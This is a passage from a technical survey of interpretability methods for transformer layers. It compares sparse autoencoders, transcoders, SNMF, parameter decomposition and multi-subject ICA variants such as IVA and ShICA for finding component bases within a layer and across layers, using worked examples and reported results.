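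At the same sparsity, replacing a state with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more than replacing an attention or MLP output, even though the reconstructions missed roughly similar shares of the variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because one layer's output is a small part of the state. Suppose an update is a tenth as long as the state, and each reconstruction misses 20% of the squared length of its target. The error in the state is then about 45% of the state's length, but the error in the update is only about 4.5% of the state's length. So a small rise in loss is weak evidence that an SAE has captured an update well.

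Reconstruction error also depends on token position. For attention outputs, it grows over roughly the first 100 tokens of a text and then levels off, while for MLP outputs it peaks around the tenth token. A sample for ICA should therefore include late positions, since short texts would under-represent the attention outputs that are hardest to reconstruct.

### From the result to the computation

An MLP's output can be easy to label even when its cause is unknown. Suppose a neuron depends on two binary features of its input, where $p$ is 1 if the token is *bank* and $q$ is 1 if the text is about money. The neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1)$, so it is active only when both features are present, and it then adds one unit along a direction $r$ to the MLP's output.

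ICA or an SAE on the output could find $r$ and the tokens where the layer adds it, but not the rule. A linear map from the input would not reproduce the rule either. If the four combinations of $p$ and $q$ are equally common, the best linear prediction is $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q - \tfrac14$, which gives 0.75 when both features are present and 0.25 when only one is.

A transcoder can represent the rule. Its encoder computes one number per latent from the MLP's input $x$. A sparsity step keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each surviving latent's direction by its activation and adds the results, which gives a prediction of the MLP's output. Training minimises

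$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) - b_2 \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

An SAE on the output has nearly the same objective, but its encoder receives $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ instead of $x$. In the example, a single latent with encoder weights of 1 on $p$ and $q$, a bias of −1 and the decoder direction $r$ would be exact if the sparsity step also removes negative values. The encoder weights are the same for every text, so a researcher can use them to see what activates a latent without running the model.

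Sparsity limits what a transcoder can copy. While the same $k$ latents stay active, the transcoder is a linear map of rank at most $k$, plus a constant. A ReLU MLP is also linear as long as the same neurons stay active, but its rank can be much higher. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path that skips the latents:

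$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

They trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLPs of four models, using 8 billion tokens each, and plain transcoders on the smallest model. The table gives the detection score (an automated interpretability score on which chance is 50%) and the percentage increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the real MLP output.

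| Model | Active latents | Detection: SAE | Detection: plain transcoder | Detection: skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: plain transcoder | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7% | – | 83.8% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
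| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7% | – | 79.4% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8% | – | 79.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders beat SAEs on both measures in every row. Plain transcoders are easier to interpret than SAEs but do more damage to the model. Lieberum and colleagues also found that plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs at equal sparsity in Gemma 2 2B, contrary to an earlier result on GPT-2 Small. They suggested several possible reasons, including the different design of Gemma's MLPs and an error in one of the implementations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted skip transcoders because the skip connection restores the fidelity that plain transcoders lose.

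However, the skip path is a dense matrix that nobody has interpreted. Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work and did not report how much of each update passes through it. If the path supplied half of an update, the latents would explain only the other half, however good their labels. A fair comparison with ICA would report the contributions of the skip path and the latents separately.

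### A model with known parts

Detection scores measure whether people or language models can describe a latent, but they don't prove that it corresponds to something the MLP computes. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model where researchers can check this correspondence. The model has five layers and a width of 256, and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 are active at a time, so its output is a sum of at most 8 known vectors. The neurons are fairly interpretable, with an automated score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

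The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time. For each true output vector, they found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine with it. The average cosine was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, while random vectors in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, at 0.010 of the output's variation against 0.038 for the SAE. It still did better when the team varied the sparsity level and the type of sparsity, with three random seeds each.

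This is strong evidence against treating the directions in an output SAE as the ones the model uses. The SAE recovered the directions poorly even though the data fit its assumptions exactly, including the number of directions and the sparsity. But the evidence comes from one small model, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that its neurons mostly represent surface patterns and simple story conventions. They did not test ICA, which could return at most 256 components here, or one for every 32 neurons.

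A second experiment shows how a dense MLP can write along more directions than it has neurons. The team trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse one, and it reproduced all but about 8% of the output's variation. On average, about 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of what activated each new one. One new neuron was involved in predicting body parts, verbs after *they*, and expressions of time. The output was still approximately a sum of a few of the 8,192 original vectors, but it was no longer possible to tell which ones from the new neurons.

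### A lighter factorisation

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) needs far less machinery than a transcoder. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to the neuron activations inside the MLP. Let $G$ be a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per token. SNMF approximates it as

$$G \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0 ,$$

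where each of the $k$ columns of $Z$ is a feature, meaning a weighted group of neurons, and $Y$ records how much of each feature is present at each token. For example, the features $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$ with amounts 2 and 1 give the activations $(2, 3, -1)$. An amount can't be negative, so a feature can only be present or absent, and the arbitrary signs of ICA do not arise.

The algorithm alternates between solving for $Z$ with $Y$ fixed and improving $Y$ with $Z$ fixed. It keeps only the largest weights in each feature, so each feature involves a small group of neurons. Multiplying a feature by the MLP's output matrix gives the direction that this group writes to the residual stream. An output direction from ICA or an SAE doesn't specify a group of neurons in this way.

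In a test of the features of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, a language model described each feature and wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. The test is easy to pass, since any positive difference counts, but the public SAEs on MLP outputs did about equally well.

SNMF steered Gemma and Llama better than the SAEs did at every layer tested. The team amplified one feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and a language model rated how well the text expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was. SNMF also often matched or beat a supervised method, which takes the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept.

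The comparison is uneven. SNMF had only 100 features per layer, which probably cover broad and common concepts. They were compared with 100 random latents from dictionaries of thousands, many of which are likely to be narrow. Shafran and colleagues also trained an SAE with 100 latents on the same data, and SNMF outperformed it too, but SAEs normally have far more latents and training data. The researchers left out ICA because earlier studies had found it weaker than SAEs in causal tests, so the experiment can't show whether a linear method would have steered as well as SNMF.

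In their analysis of weekdays, the SNMF features for the seven days share a core group of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised *Monday* by 2.0 and lowered the other six. Factorising the features again with a smaller $k$ merges specific days into broader concepts such as the end of the week.

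"Monday" and "day of the week" are correlated features, like French text and French articles, so a single ICA fit could not return both unchanged.

Shafran and colleagues always used fewer than 500 features, and they say that using more would take further engineering. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at large scale are still limited. SNMF therefore takes little compute to find the main neuron groups in a layer, but it is not yet a replacement for a large dictionary.

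### Why attention is harder

A transcoder works for an MLP because the MLP's output at a position depends only on its input there. An attention output also depends on the states at earlier positions and on how much weight each head gives them, so no function of the current state alone can fully predict it. A latent that describes the output also does not show where the information came from.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried a multitoken transcoder, which runs on a whole text at once. An encoder first computes latent activations $z_i(j)$ at every source position $j$. Each latent has its own fixed mixture of the model's existing heads, with a weight $c_{ih}$ for head $h$. This mixture moves the activations to their destination, where the decoder direction $d_i$ turns them into a part of the predicted output. Leaving out constants, the prediction at position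 $t$ is

$$\hat a(t) = \sum_i d_i \sum_{j \le t} \Big( \sum_h c_{ih}\, \alpha^{(h)}_{tj} \Big) z_i(j) ,$$

where $\alpha^{(h)}_{tj}$ is again the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$. The mixture can also include an artificial head that attends only to the current position.

The weights $c_{ih}$ can be negative, and the team often saw latents that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Suppose such a latent has weights of 1 and −1. If its encoder gives 3 at both tokens, the result is 0. If the encoder gives 0 at the previous token and 3 at the current one, the result is 3, so the latent responds to a change between tokens. A component of the attention output would be active at the same tokens, but one could not identify the comparison from its direction alone. One could recover the source positions separately for each token, whereas a multitoken transcoder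 learns one source and one mixture of heads for all texts.

With 100,000 latents on one layer of an 18-layer model, the team found many readable patterns, including latents that attend to surprising items in a list. When they restricted every latent to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active latents for the same error, and the latents more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. This suggests that attention features spread across several heads, in which case separate ICA fits for each head would miss them.

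Multitoken transcoders copy the model's attention weights, so they cannot explain why a head attends to one position and not another. Jermyn and colleagues first tried to learn a wide replacement layer with many simple heads, which might have explained this, but they could not train it well. A later idea is to split queries and keys, the two vectors whose match determines attention, into paired features. They present all of this as preliminary work, comparable to a short talk at a lab meeting. Multitoken transcoders are also less convenient to train than SAEs because they need full texts instead of separate positions.

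### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the layer's weights, not in its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top ,$$

plus a small remainder. Each term, or subcomponent, reads its input along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

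Many sums of this kind give the same matrix, so training favors one in which few subcomponents matter at any one token. A separate network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a factor between $g_c$ and 1, so one with importance 1 stays at full strength and one with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The model's predictions should hardly change whichever factors in this range are used, and a penalty keeps the importances low.

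Switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together would be too weak a test, though an easier one. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 units of a feature and another removes 5. Switching off both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant, even though switching off only one shifts the output by 5 units. Training therefore uses random factors and also searches for the factors that do the most damage.

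Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were ever in use, and an average of 205 mattered at a given token. One of them, a query subcomponent in the second attention layer, activates on forms of *to be* and similar linking verbs. A key subcomponent in the same layer activates on *it*. Together they detect phrases such as *it is*. Apart from the model's encoding of position, such a pair adds

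$$(V_Q \cdot x_t)\,(U_Q^{(h)} \cdot U_K^{(h)})\,(V_K \cdot x_j)$$

to the score that determines how much head $h$ attends from position $t$ to position $j$. This describes part of the reason for the attention itself, which neither multitoken transcoders nor components of the attention output can do. Most query and key subcomponents in that layer also have weight in every head.

The method can also split an update. The subcomponents of the MLP's output matrix divide the MLP output into terms $U_c\,(V_c \cdot g)$, where $g$ is the vector of neuron activations, plus the remainder and any constant. Each $U_c$ plays the role of an ICA writing direction. An ICA score gives only the amount that the layer added, while the causal importance also estimates whether the model's prediction depended on that addition.

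The subcomponents reproduce the original model with mixed fidelity. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and all the subcomponents together give 2.72. With only those of nonzero importance, the loss rises to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging permitted factors. After 20 steps, the predictions had a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83 from the original model's. After 160 steps, it was 25. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability could score at most 10.8 in the usual direction of that measure. They argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but it's hard to call the unimportant subcomponents irrelevant when some combination of them can damage the predictions this much.

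At the same sparsity, the subcomponents gave a lower loss than transcoders in all four MLPs. But the subcomponents had been trained on the model's final predictions, and the transcoders on each layer's output. When both were trained on the same objectives, the subcomponents had no consistent advantage, although they were less prone to overfit the objective. The number of subcomponents also did not grow when the team allowed more of them, whereas larger transcoders split their latents into narrower ones.

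The method achieves these gains, but it is demanding to train because it has to run the whole model repeatedly and balance five loss terms. The model it decomposed is less than a hundredth the size of Gemma 2 9B, which already has SAEs at every layer.

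## Ways to build one component basis for several layers

ICA returns components in an arbitrary order, so fitting two layers separately does not show which components correspond. Brain imaging researchers have the same problem when they fit each person's data separately, as *Comparison of IVA and GIG-ICA in Brain Functional Network Estimation* explains. They have therefore developed several ways to analyse many subjects together. The algebra applies to layers almost unchanged, but hardly anyone has tried these methods on a transformer.

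### Shared directions and shared scores

"One basis for several layers" can mean two things. Let $x_l$ be the centred activation vector of a token at layer $l$, either a state or an update. If the layers share directions, then

$$x_l = D\,s_l ,$$

so a single writing map $D$ serves every layer, and each layer has its own scores. If they share scores, then

$$x_l = D_l\,s ,$$

so each token has a single set of scores, and each layer has its own writing map.

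Sharing directions across layers makes sense if a concept such as "finance" has the same direction in every layer and layers differ only in when they write along it. This is somewhat plausible because all layers add to the same residual stream, and anything that later layers don't change keeps its direction to the end.

Shared scores suit a model in which the information stays the same while the layers re-encode it. Suppose the update is a linear function of the state, $u_{l+1} = (B - I)h_l$, so that $h_{l+1} = Bh_l$, and suppose $B$ is invertible. By equivariance, the ICA scores then stay the same from one layer to the next, while each direction $d_i$ becomes $Bd_i$. Real layers are nonlinear, and attention brings in information from other positions, so scores can persist only approximately, and probably better for some components than for others.

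The two forms of sharing also differ in how much they can represent. If $D$ has $d$ independent columns, it can reconstruct every vector at every layer exactly. But the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small produce $12 \times 768 = 9{,}216$ numbers per token, which 768 shared scores generally can't reproduce in full. Explained variance is therefore useful for evaluating shared scores, though not for evaluating a complete basis at one layer.

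### A feature that changes direction

A small example with two layers of two dimensions each shows how the constructions differ. It has two independent features, each zero on 95% of tokens, with unit variance and an excess kurtosis of 17. At layer 1, the feature directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Layer 2 rotates the space by 53 degrees, which changes the directions to $(0.6, 0.8)$ for feature 1 and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ for feature 2 but leaves the scores the same. A token with a score of 2 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2 therefore has the state $(2, 0)$ after layer 1 and $(1.2, 1.6)$ after layer 2.

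The right answer is two components, each with one score per token and a different direction at each layer.

| Construction | Data for GPT-2 Small and a million tokens | What the layers share | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | One matrix, 12,000,000 × 768 | Directions | Blends of the two features |
| Side by side | One matrix, 1,000,000 × 9,216 | Scores | Both features, with a direction at each layer |
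| Matched | Twelve matrices, 1,000,000 × 768, fitted separately | Nothing during the fit | Right pairs by score correlation, wrong pairs by cosine |
| Partly shared | Twelve matrices, 1,000,000 × 768, fitted together | Related scores | Both features, already paired |

Of these methods, only cosine matching seems to have been used with ICA on a transformer, in the explorer that Liu and Han built to link components in neighbouring layers. Researchers have trained sparse dictionaries on pooled activations and on side-by-side activations, but nobody seems to have fitted ICA to either, or fitted the partly shared models to transformer layers.

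### Pooling the layers

An analyst can pool the layers by stacking their activations into one tall matrix and running ICA once. *Transdermal optical imaging revealed different spatiotemporal patterns of facial cardiovascular activities* used this method on signals from ten regions of the face, joining the participants' recordings end to end so that all participants shared one map from components to regions.

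Pooling fails in the rotating example because the data contain four directions and a plane allows only two components. With kurtosis as the contrast, the fit returns $(0.95, -0.32)$ and $(0.32, 0.95)$. The score of the first component is $0.95\,s_1 - 0.32\,s_2$ at layer 1 and $0.32\,s_1 - 0.95\,s_2$ at layer 2. An annotator would label this component as feature 1 from layer 1 examples and as feature 2 from layer 2 examples. The component's excess kurtosis is 13.9, so a check for heavy tails would not reveal the problem.

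Even when the directions stay fixed across layers, differences between layers can produce components that only identify the layer. Suppose the values along some direction are Gaussian with variance 1 at all 12 layers, but their mean is 10 at the last layer and 0 at the others. The pooled values have an excess kurtosis of about 5.5, due entirely to the difference in means rather than to anything in the text. Subtracting each layer's mean removes this component.

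Differences in scale cause a similar problem. If the last layer's values are ten times as large as those of the other layers, pooling gives even a Gaussian direction an excess kurtosis of about 26. Dividing each layer by one number, such as the typical length of its centred vectors, corrects the overall difference without changing any directions. Whitening each layer separately would correct the scale in every direction, but it applies a different linear map to each layer. A direction common to the whitened layers would then correspond to a different direction at each layer of the residual stream, so the layers would no longer share a basis there.

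Pooling makes more sense for updates than for states. A token's successive states are largely copies of each other, so 12 million pooled states contain much less information than 12 million independent samples. Pooled updates can also show which layers write along a direction and with which sign. In the earlier example, where layer 3 adds 4 units of a finance feature and layer 9 removes them, one component would have scores of opposite sign at the two layers.

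### Placing the layers side by side

The alternative is to keep one row per token and join the layers' columns. Brain imaging researchers use this arrangement more often than pooling. According to *Analytic Programming with fMRI Data*, the usual form of group ICA assumes that subjects share spatial networks but have different time courses. In that analysis, the samples are brain locations, and each subject adds time points as extra variables. Here the samples are tokens, and each layer adds 768 columns.

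In the rotating example, the joined vectors have four numbers but vary in only two dimensions. If we first reduce them to those two dimensions, ICA recovers both features. Feature 1 writes along $(1, 0, 0.6, 0.8)$, where the first two numbers are its direction at layer 1 and the last two are its direction at layer 2.

For GPT-2 Small, the covariance matrix has $9{,}216^2$ entries, or about 85 million. At four bytes each, they take 340 megabytes, so storing the matrix is not the main obstacle. But each FastICA iteration would take roughly 144 times as much arithmetic as at a single layer, and many of the 9,216 components might belong to only one layer. Group ICA therefore reduces the data with principal component analysis first. *Snowball ICA* describes a procedure that reduces each subject's data separately, typically keeping 90% of the variance, then joins the results and reduces them again.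 *Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis* describes a last step, back-reconstruction, which recovers each dataset's own version of the components.

Reducing the joined data tends to keep features that the layers share. A feature with variance 1 and the same scores at each of 12 layers has variance 12 along a single joint direction, while a signal with variance 5 at only one layer still has variance 5. Reducing each layer separately beforehand does not favour shared features, and it can remove a feature that is weak at every layer before the joint reduction could pick it up. The joint reduction is also sensitive to scale. In a transformer, a layer with large activations would dominate it unless the analyst rescaled them. *Data‐Driven EEG‐fMRI Fusion*, a review of methods for combining two kinds of brain recording, lists sensitivity to feature scaling among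 the limits of a related form of group ICA.

Side-by-side fits are particularly useful for updates, because updates add up. Let $D_{i,l}$ be the writing vector of component $i$ at layer $l$, so that

$$u_l = \bar u_l + \sum_i s_i\,D_{i,l} + e_l ,$$

where $e_l$ is whatever the reduction discarded. Summing over the layers gives

$$h_L - h_0 = \sum_l \bar u_l + \sum_i s_i \Big(\sum_l D_{i,l}\Big) + \sum_l e_l .$$

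The sum of the component's writing vectors is therefore its total contribution to the final state per unit of score. If it writes $(2, 0)$ at layer 3, $(1, 1)$ at layer 5 and $(-1, 0)$ at layer 9, the total is $(2, 1)$, and a token with a score of 3 receives $(6, 3)$. Partial sums give its contribution up to a given layer, which is $(2, 0)$ after layer 3 and $(3, 1)$ after layer 5. The finance feature that layer 3 adds and layer 9 removes has a total of zero, even though the states between those layers contain it.

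Finding a component's total across layers requires updates in their original units. If the analyst divided each layer's updates by a constant, multiplying that layer's writing vectors by the same constant restores the units. If the updates were row-normalised, each row has its own scale, so no fixed vector gives the component's total.

The total also doesn't show whether one layer's contribution causes another's. If layer 5 writes $(1, 1)$ only because it detects what layer 3 wrote, removing the component's contribution at layer 3 would also remove the one at layer 5. If the two layers respond independently to the same earlier feature, layer 5's contribution would remain.

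When the layers' vectors are placed side by side, the choice between states and updates also matters less than it did for a single layer. The states are running sums of the updates, so the list $(h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L)$ is an invertible linear function of the list $(h_0, u_1, \dots, u_L)$. Because ICA is equivariant, its optimal scores are the same for both lists, and the writing vectors for the states are the running sums of those for the updates. This equivalence holds for a full fit without row normalisation. Once principal component analysis discards some directions, the results can differ, because a persistent feature is counted again at every layer in the states but only where a layer writes it in the updates.

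### Matching separate fits

Matching leaves the single-layer fits unchanged. An analyst computes a similarity for every pair of components from two layers, then looks for the best one-to-one pairing. The similarity can be based on the components' scores on the same tokens or on the cosine between their directions. Both measures need absolute values because the components' signs are arbitrary.

In the rotating example, separate fits find the correct scores at both layers, and the score correlations are 1 for the right pairs and 0 for the wrong ones. Matching by cosine would instead pair feature 1 with feature 2, because feature 1's direction at layer 1 has an absolute cosine of 0.6 with its own direction at layer 2 and 0.8 with feature 2's direction there. In this plane, cosine matching picks the right pairs only if the rotation is less than 45 degrees. Neighbouring states may usually meet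 that condition, since one update is a small part of the state, but cosine matching is riskier for distant layers and for updates.

Matching the most similar pair first can miss the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose component A has a similarity of 0.9 with $a$ and 0.8 with $b$, while B has 0.8 with $a$ and 0.1 with $b$. Matching A with $a$ first leaves B with $b$, for a total of 1.0, while the other pairing totals 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total. *Modeling Shared Responses in Neuroimaging Studies through MultiView ICA* (Richard, Gresele and colleagues, 2020) uses it in a baseline called PermICA, which matches every subject's components to those of a reference subject, then repeats the matching with the average of the aligned components as the new reference.

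One-to-one pairing gives every component a partner, even if nothing at the other layer corresponds to it, so it needs a threshold to exclude weak pairs. It also cannot represent a feature that splits in two. Errors accumulate along a chain of layers. If each link is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, all 11 links across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small are correct only 57% of the time.

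Matching components across layers takes the least new work. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* provides separate fits for all 26 layers, and comparing their directions would not require running the model. Correlating scores would require running it on some text. Unmatched components could also be useful. All layers write to the same coordinates, so the combined directions from several layers form an overcomplete set. ICA Lens lists a similar project as future work, with different texts in place of different layers.

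### Partly shared models

Pooling and joining assume exact sharing, while matching looks for it only after the fits are complete. Independent vector analysis (IVA) fits the layers together but gives each layer its own writing map and scores. Component $i$ at one layer can depend on component $i$ at the other layers, but not on any other component there. *Independent Vector Analysis* (Anderson, Fu and colleagues, 2013) traces the name to work on recordings that engineers had split into frequency bands. Separate ICA fits recovered the sources in each band, but the engineers still had to work out which components in different bands came from the same source.

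For independent samples, and in the notation used here, IVA minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\sum_l H\big(s_i^{(l)}\big) - I\big(s_i^{(1)}, \dots, s_i^{(L)}\big)\Big] - \sum_l \log \lvert\det R_l\rvert ,$$

where $H$ is entropy, $I$ is the mutual information among the scores of component $i$ at all layers, and $R_l$ is the reading map of layer $l$. The entropies and the determinants together amount to a separate ICA at each layer. The mutual information lowers the objective when components with the same number depend on each other, and this puts them in the same order. For two Gaussian scores with a correlation of 0.9, for example, it is 0.83, and for uncorrelated ones it is zero, so swapping two such components at one layer would raise the objective by 1.66. *Development of ICA and IVA Algorithms with Application to Medical Image Analysis* (2018) emphasises that no later matching step is needed.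 If a component depends on nothing at the other layers, IVA can still separate it, but its partner is arbitrary.

IVA can also detect dependence that correlation misses. One common version assumes that the density of a component's scores across layers is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_l \big(s_i^{(l)}\big)^2}\Big).$$

Under this density, the scores tend to be large on the same tokens, whatever their signs. Suppose layer 9 strengthens what layer 3 wrote on half the tokens and cancels it on the rest. The two updates' scores would have zero correlation, so matching by score correlation would miss the link. This version of IVA could still find it. IVA's statistical theory is less developed than its algorithms. In *Independent vector analysis*, Arvila, Nordhausen and colleagues (2025) consider the methods' statistical properties largely unexplored.

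IVA returns a separate score for each layer and no common one. MultiView ICA, the main method of Richard, Gresele and colleagues, assumes that there is a common score and that each subject deviates from it:

$$x_l = A_l\,(s + n_l) ,$$

where $A_l$ is the writing map of subject $l$ (here, layer $l$) and $n_l$ is Gaussian noise, independent between subjects and with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for all components. With $R_l = A_l^{-1}$ and the average reading $\bar s = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l R_l x_l$, the fit minimises the average over samples of

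$$-\sum_l \log\lvert\det R_l\rvert + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_l \lVert R_l x_l - \bar s\rVert^2 + \sum_i f(\bar s_i) .$$

The middle term penalises disagreement between layers, and the last term favours heavy-tailed shared scores. Under this model, non-Gaussian sources are identifiable up to order, sign and scale. In the experiments, $f$ is $\log\cosh$, a contrast function also used in FastICA, and the choice of $\sigma$ made little difference to the results.

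Equal noise is a strong assumption for a transformer, where a feature may be clear in the middle layers and barely present in the early ones. Richard, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging*, therefore gave every component its own noise variance in every subject. For a Gaussian component with readings $y_l$ and noise variances $\sigma_l^2$, the best estimate of the shared score is

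$$\hat s = \frac{\sum_l y_l/\sigma_l^2}{1 + \sum_l 1/\sigma_l^2} .$$

If three layers have noise variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8 and readings of 3, 3.2 and −1, the estimate is 2.4. A plain average would give 1.7, because it weights the noisy layer as heavily as the others.

Different noise variances also make it possible to separate Gaussian components, which a single ICA fit cannot do. The model requires at least three subjects or layers, and any two Gaussian components must have different noise profiles, meaning different sets of variances across those layers or subjects when compared in order. For example, a component with noise variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 2 at three layers is identifiable from one with 2, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiset canonical correlation analysis, an older method that finds correlated directions in several datasets, cannot separate these two because their profiles contain the same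 numbers in a different order. ShICA-J, the faster of the two algorithms for the shared model, adds a step that separates them. In transformers, this might identify some of the near-Gaussian directions that single-layer ICA leaves arbitrary, although people may not be able to interpret them.

ShICA-J uses only covariances, which one can accumulate while running the model, without storing the activations. For GPT-2 Small, the covariances take up 340 megabytes, while the activations for a million tokens at all 12 layers would take up 37 gigabytes. However, ShICA-J ignores non-Gaussianity, and it failed in simulations with non-Gaussian components and equal noise. ShICA-ML, which is slower but uses both covariances and non-Gaussianity, succeeded in the same simulations.

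Both teams tested their methods on brain recordings. In one test, they learned the maps from most of the recordings, estimated the shared scores in the remaining recordings from 80% of the subjects, and used those scores to predict the other subjects' brain activity. The data included recordings of 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock* and 19 people listening to an audio version of *Forrest Gump*. MultiView ICA predicted the missing subjects' activity as well as or better than earlier methods, and ShICA-ML outperformed MultiView ICA on all four datasets. Neither method has been tested with close to 768 components. The simulations used at most 15, and the experiments on magnetic brain recordings extracted 10 or 20.

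Layers also differ from people in that each state includes the state before it, while one person's brain activity does not feed into another's. This violates the model's assumption that noise is uncorrelated across layers. If every layer adds an independent deviation of the same size, the accumulated deviations after layers 5 and 6 have a correlation of 0.91. Fitting the model to states could therefore produce a "shared" component that is only a deviation persisting from one early layer. Updates come closer to meeting the assumption but don't fully meet it, since layers respond to what earlier layers wrote.

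The test on missing subjects would also be a good test for layers, with some layers left out instead of people. It would be too easy on states, because the average of the states after layers 5 and 7 is already a good guess at the state after layer 6. Predicting left-out updates would be harder and more informative.

### Choosing a basis from the next layer's response

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) linked layers through the computation between them, rather than through statistics of their activations as in the methods above. They looked for a separate basis at each layer in which every direction affects as few directions as possible at the next. The result is a set of bases with explicit connections, so it is not a shared basis in either sense.

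The method begins like ICA. It centres the activations, discards directions with almost no variance and whitens the rest, which again leaves a rotation to choose. It chooses this rotation using the Jacobian rather than non-Gaussianity. The Jacobian is a matrix of slopes showing how much each feature of the next layer changes when each coordinate of the current layer changes slightly. Working backwards from the end of the network, the method stacks the Jacobians from many tokens and rotates the current layer to their right singular vectors. It then drops directions that hardly affect the next layer and scales the others by their influence.

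Suppose the Jacobian is the same at every token, with rows $(2, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both features of the next layer depend on both coordinates, which makes four interactions. The right singular vectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, and in these coordinates each feature depends on only one direction. If the second row were $(2, -2)$, the two singular values would be equal and any rotation of the singular vectors would be equally valid. The method then couldn't identify the sparse choice, just as ICA can't distinguish between rotations of Gaussian data.

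The method did fairly well on small networks. In an image classifier, it isolated the difference between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, while principal component analysis spread it over several. The interactions were also sparser at every layer. In transformers trained on modular addition, the method left out more directions that had no effect on the output, but the features it found were not clearly purer.

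The results were weak on both language models tested, GPT-2 Small and TinyStories-1M (a tiny model trained on children's stories). In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, which explained around 97% of their variance, but a random selection of the others was not particularly interpretable. One direction responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but this pattern did not hold for its moderate activations. Principal components were about as interpretable, and SAE latents seemed more so. With either the new basis or principal components, the team could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had at most a slight and noisy advantage. In TinyStories-1M, the new basis had a consistent advantage across the attention and MLP layers.

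Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language models because of superposition. If so, standard ICA would be expected to struggle too, because it has the same limit on the number of directions. But Liu and Han's annotators could label most of the components they sampled, including those from GPT-2 Small. The choice of rotation may therefore explain much of the poor interpretability. Different standards of evidence could also explain part of the gap. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues routinely looked at moderate activations, while Liu and Han's annotators relied mostly on the highest scores.

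## Sparse dictionaries shared across layers

Superposition is less of a problem for overcomplete sparse dictionaries than for ICA or the local interaction basis. Researchers have fitted such dictionaries to several layers at once since at least 2021, when Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun published *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*. They learned a single dictionary for the residual stream at all layers, using iterative optimisation instead of an autoencoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, believe that nobody had tracked features across layers before without choosing the features in advance. Yun and colleagues treat features at two layers as the same if they have the same direction. The layers therefore share directions but not scores, so whether a feature persists has to be measured.

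### Multi-layer SAEs

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) applied the same principle to an SAE in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They pooled the states from every layer, usually across a billion tokens of text. Each latent has the same encoder and decoder vectors at every layer, but its activation can differ between layers. States from later layers have larger norms, so the team rescaled every state before encoding it and measured errors relative to the variance.

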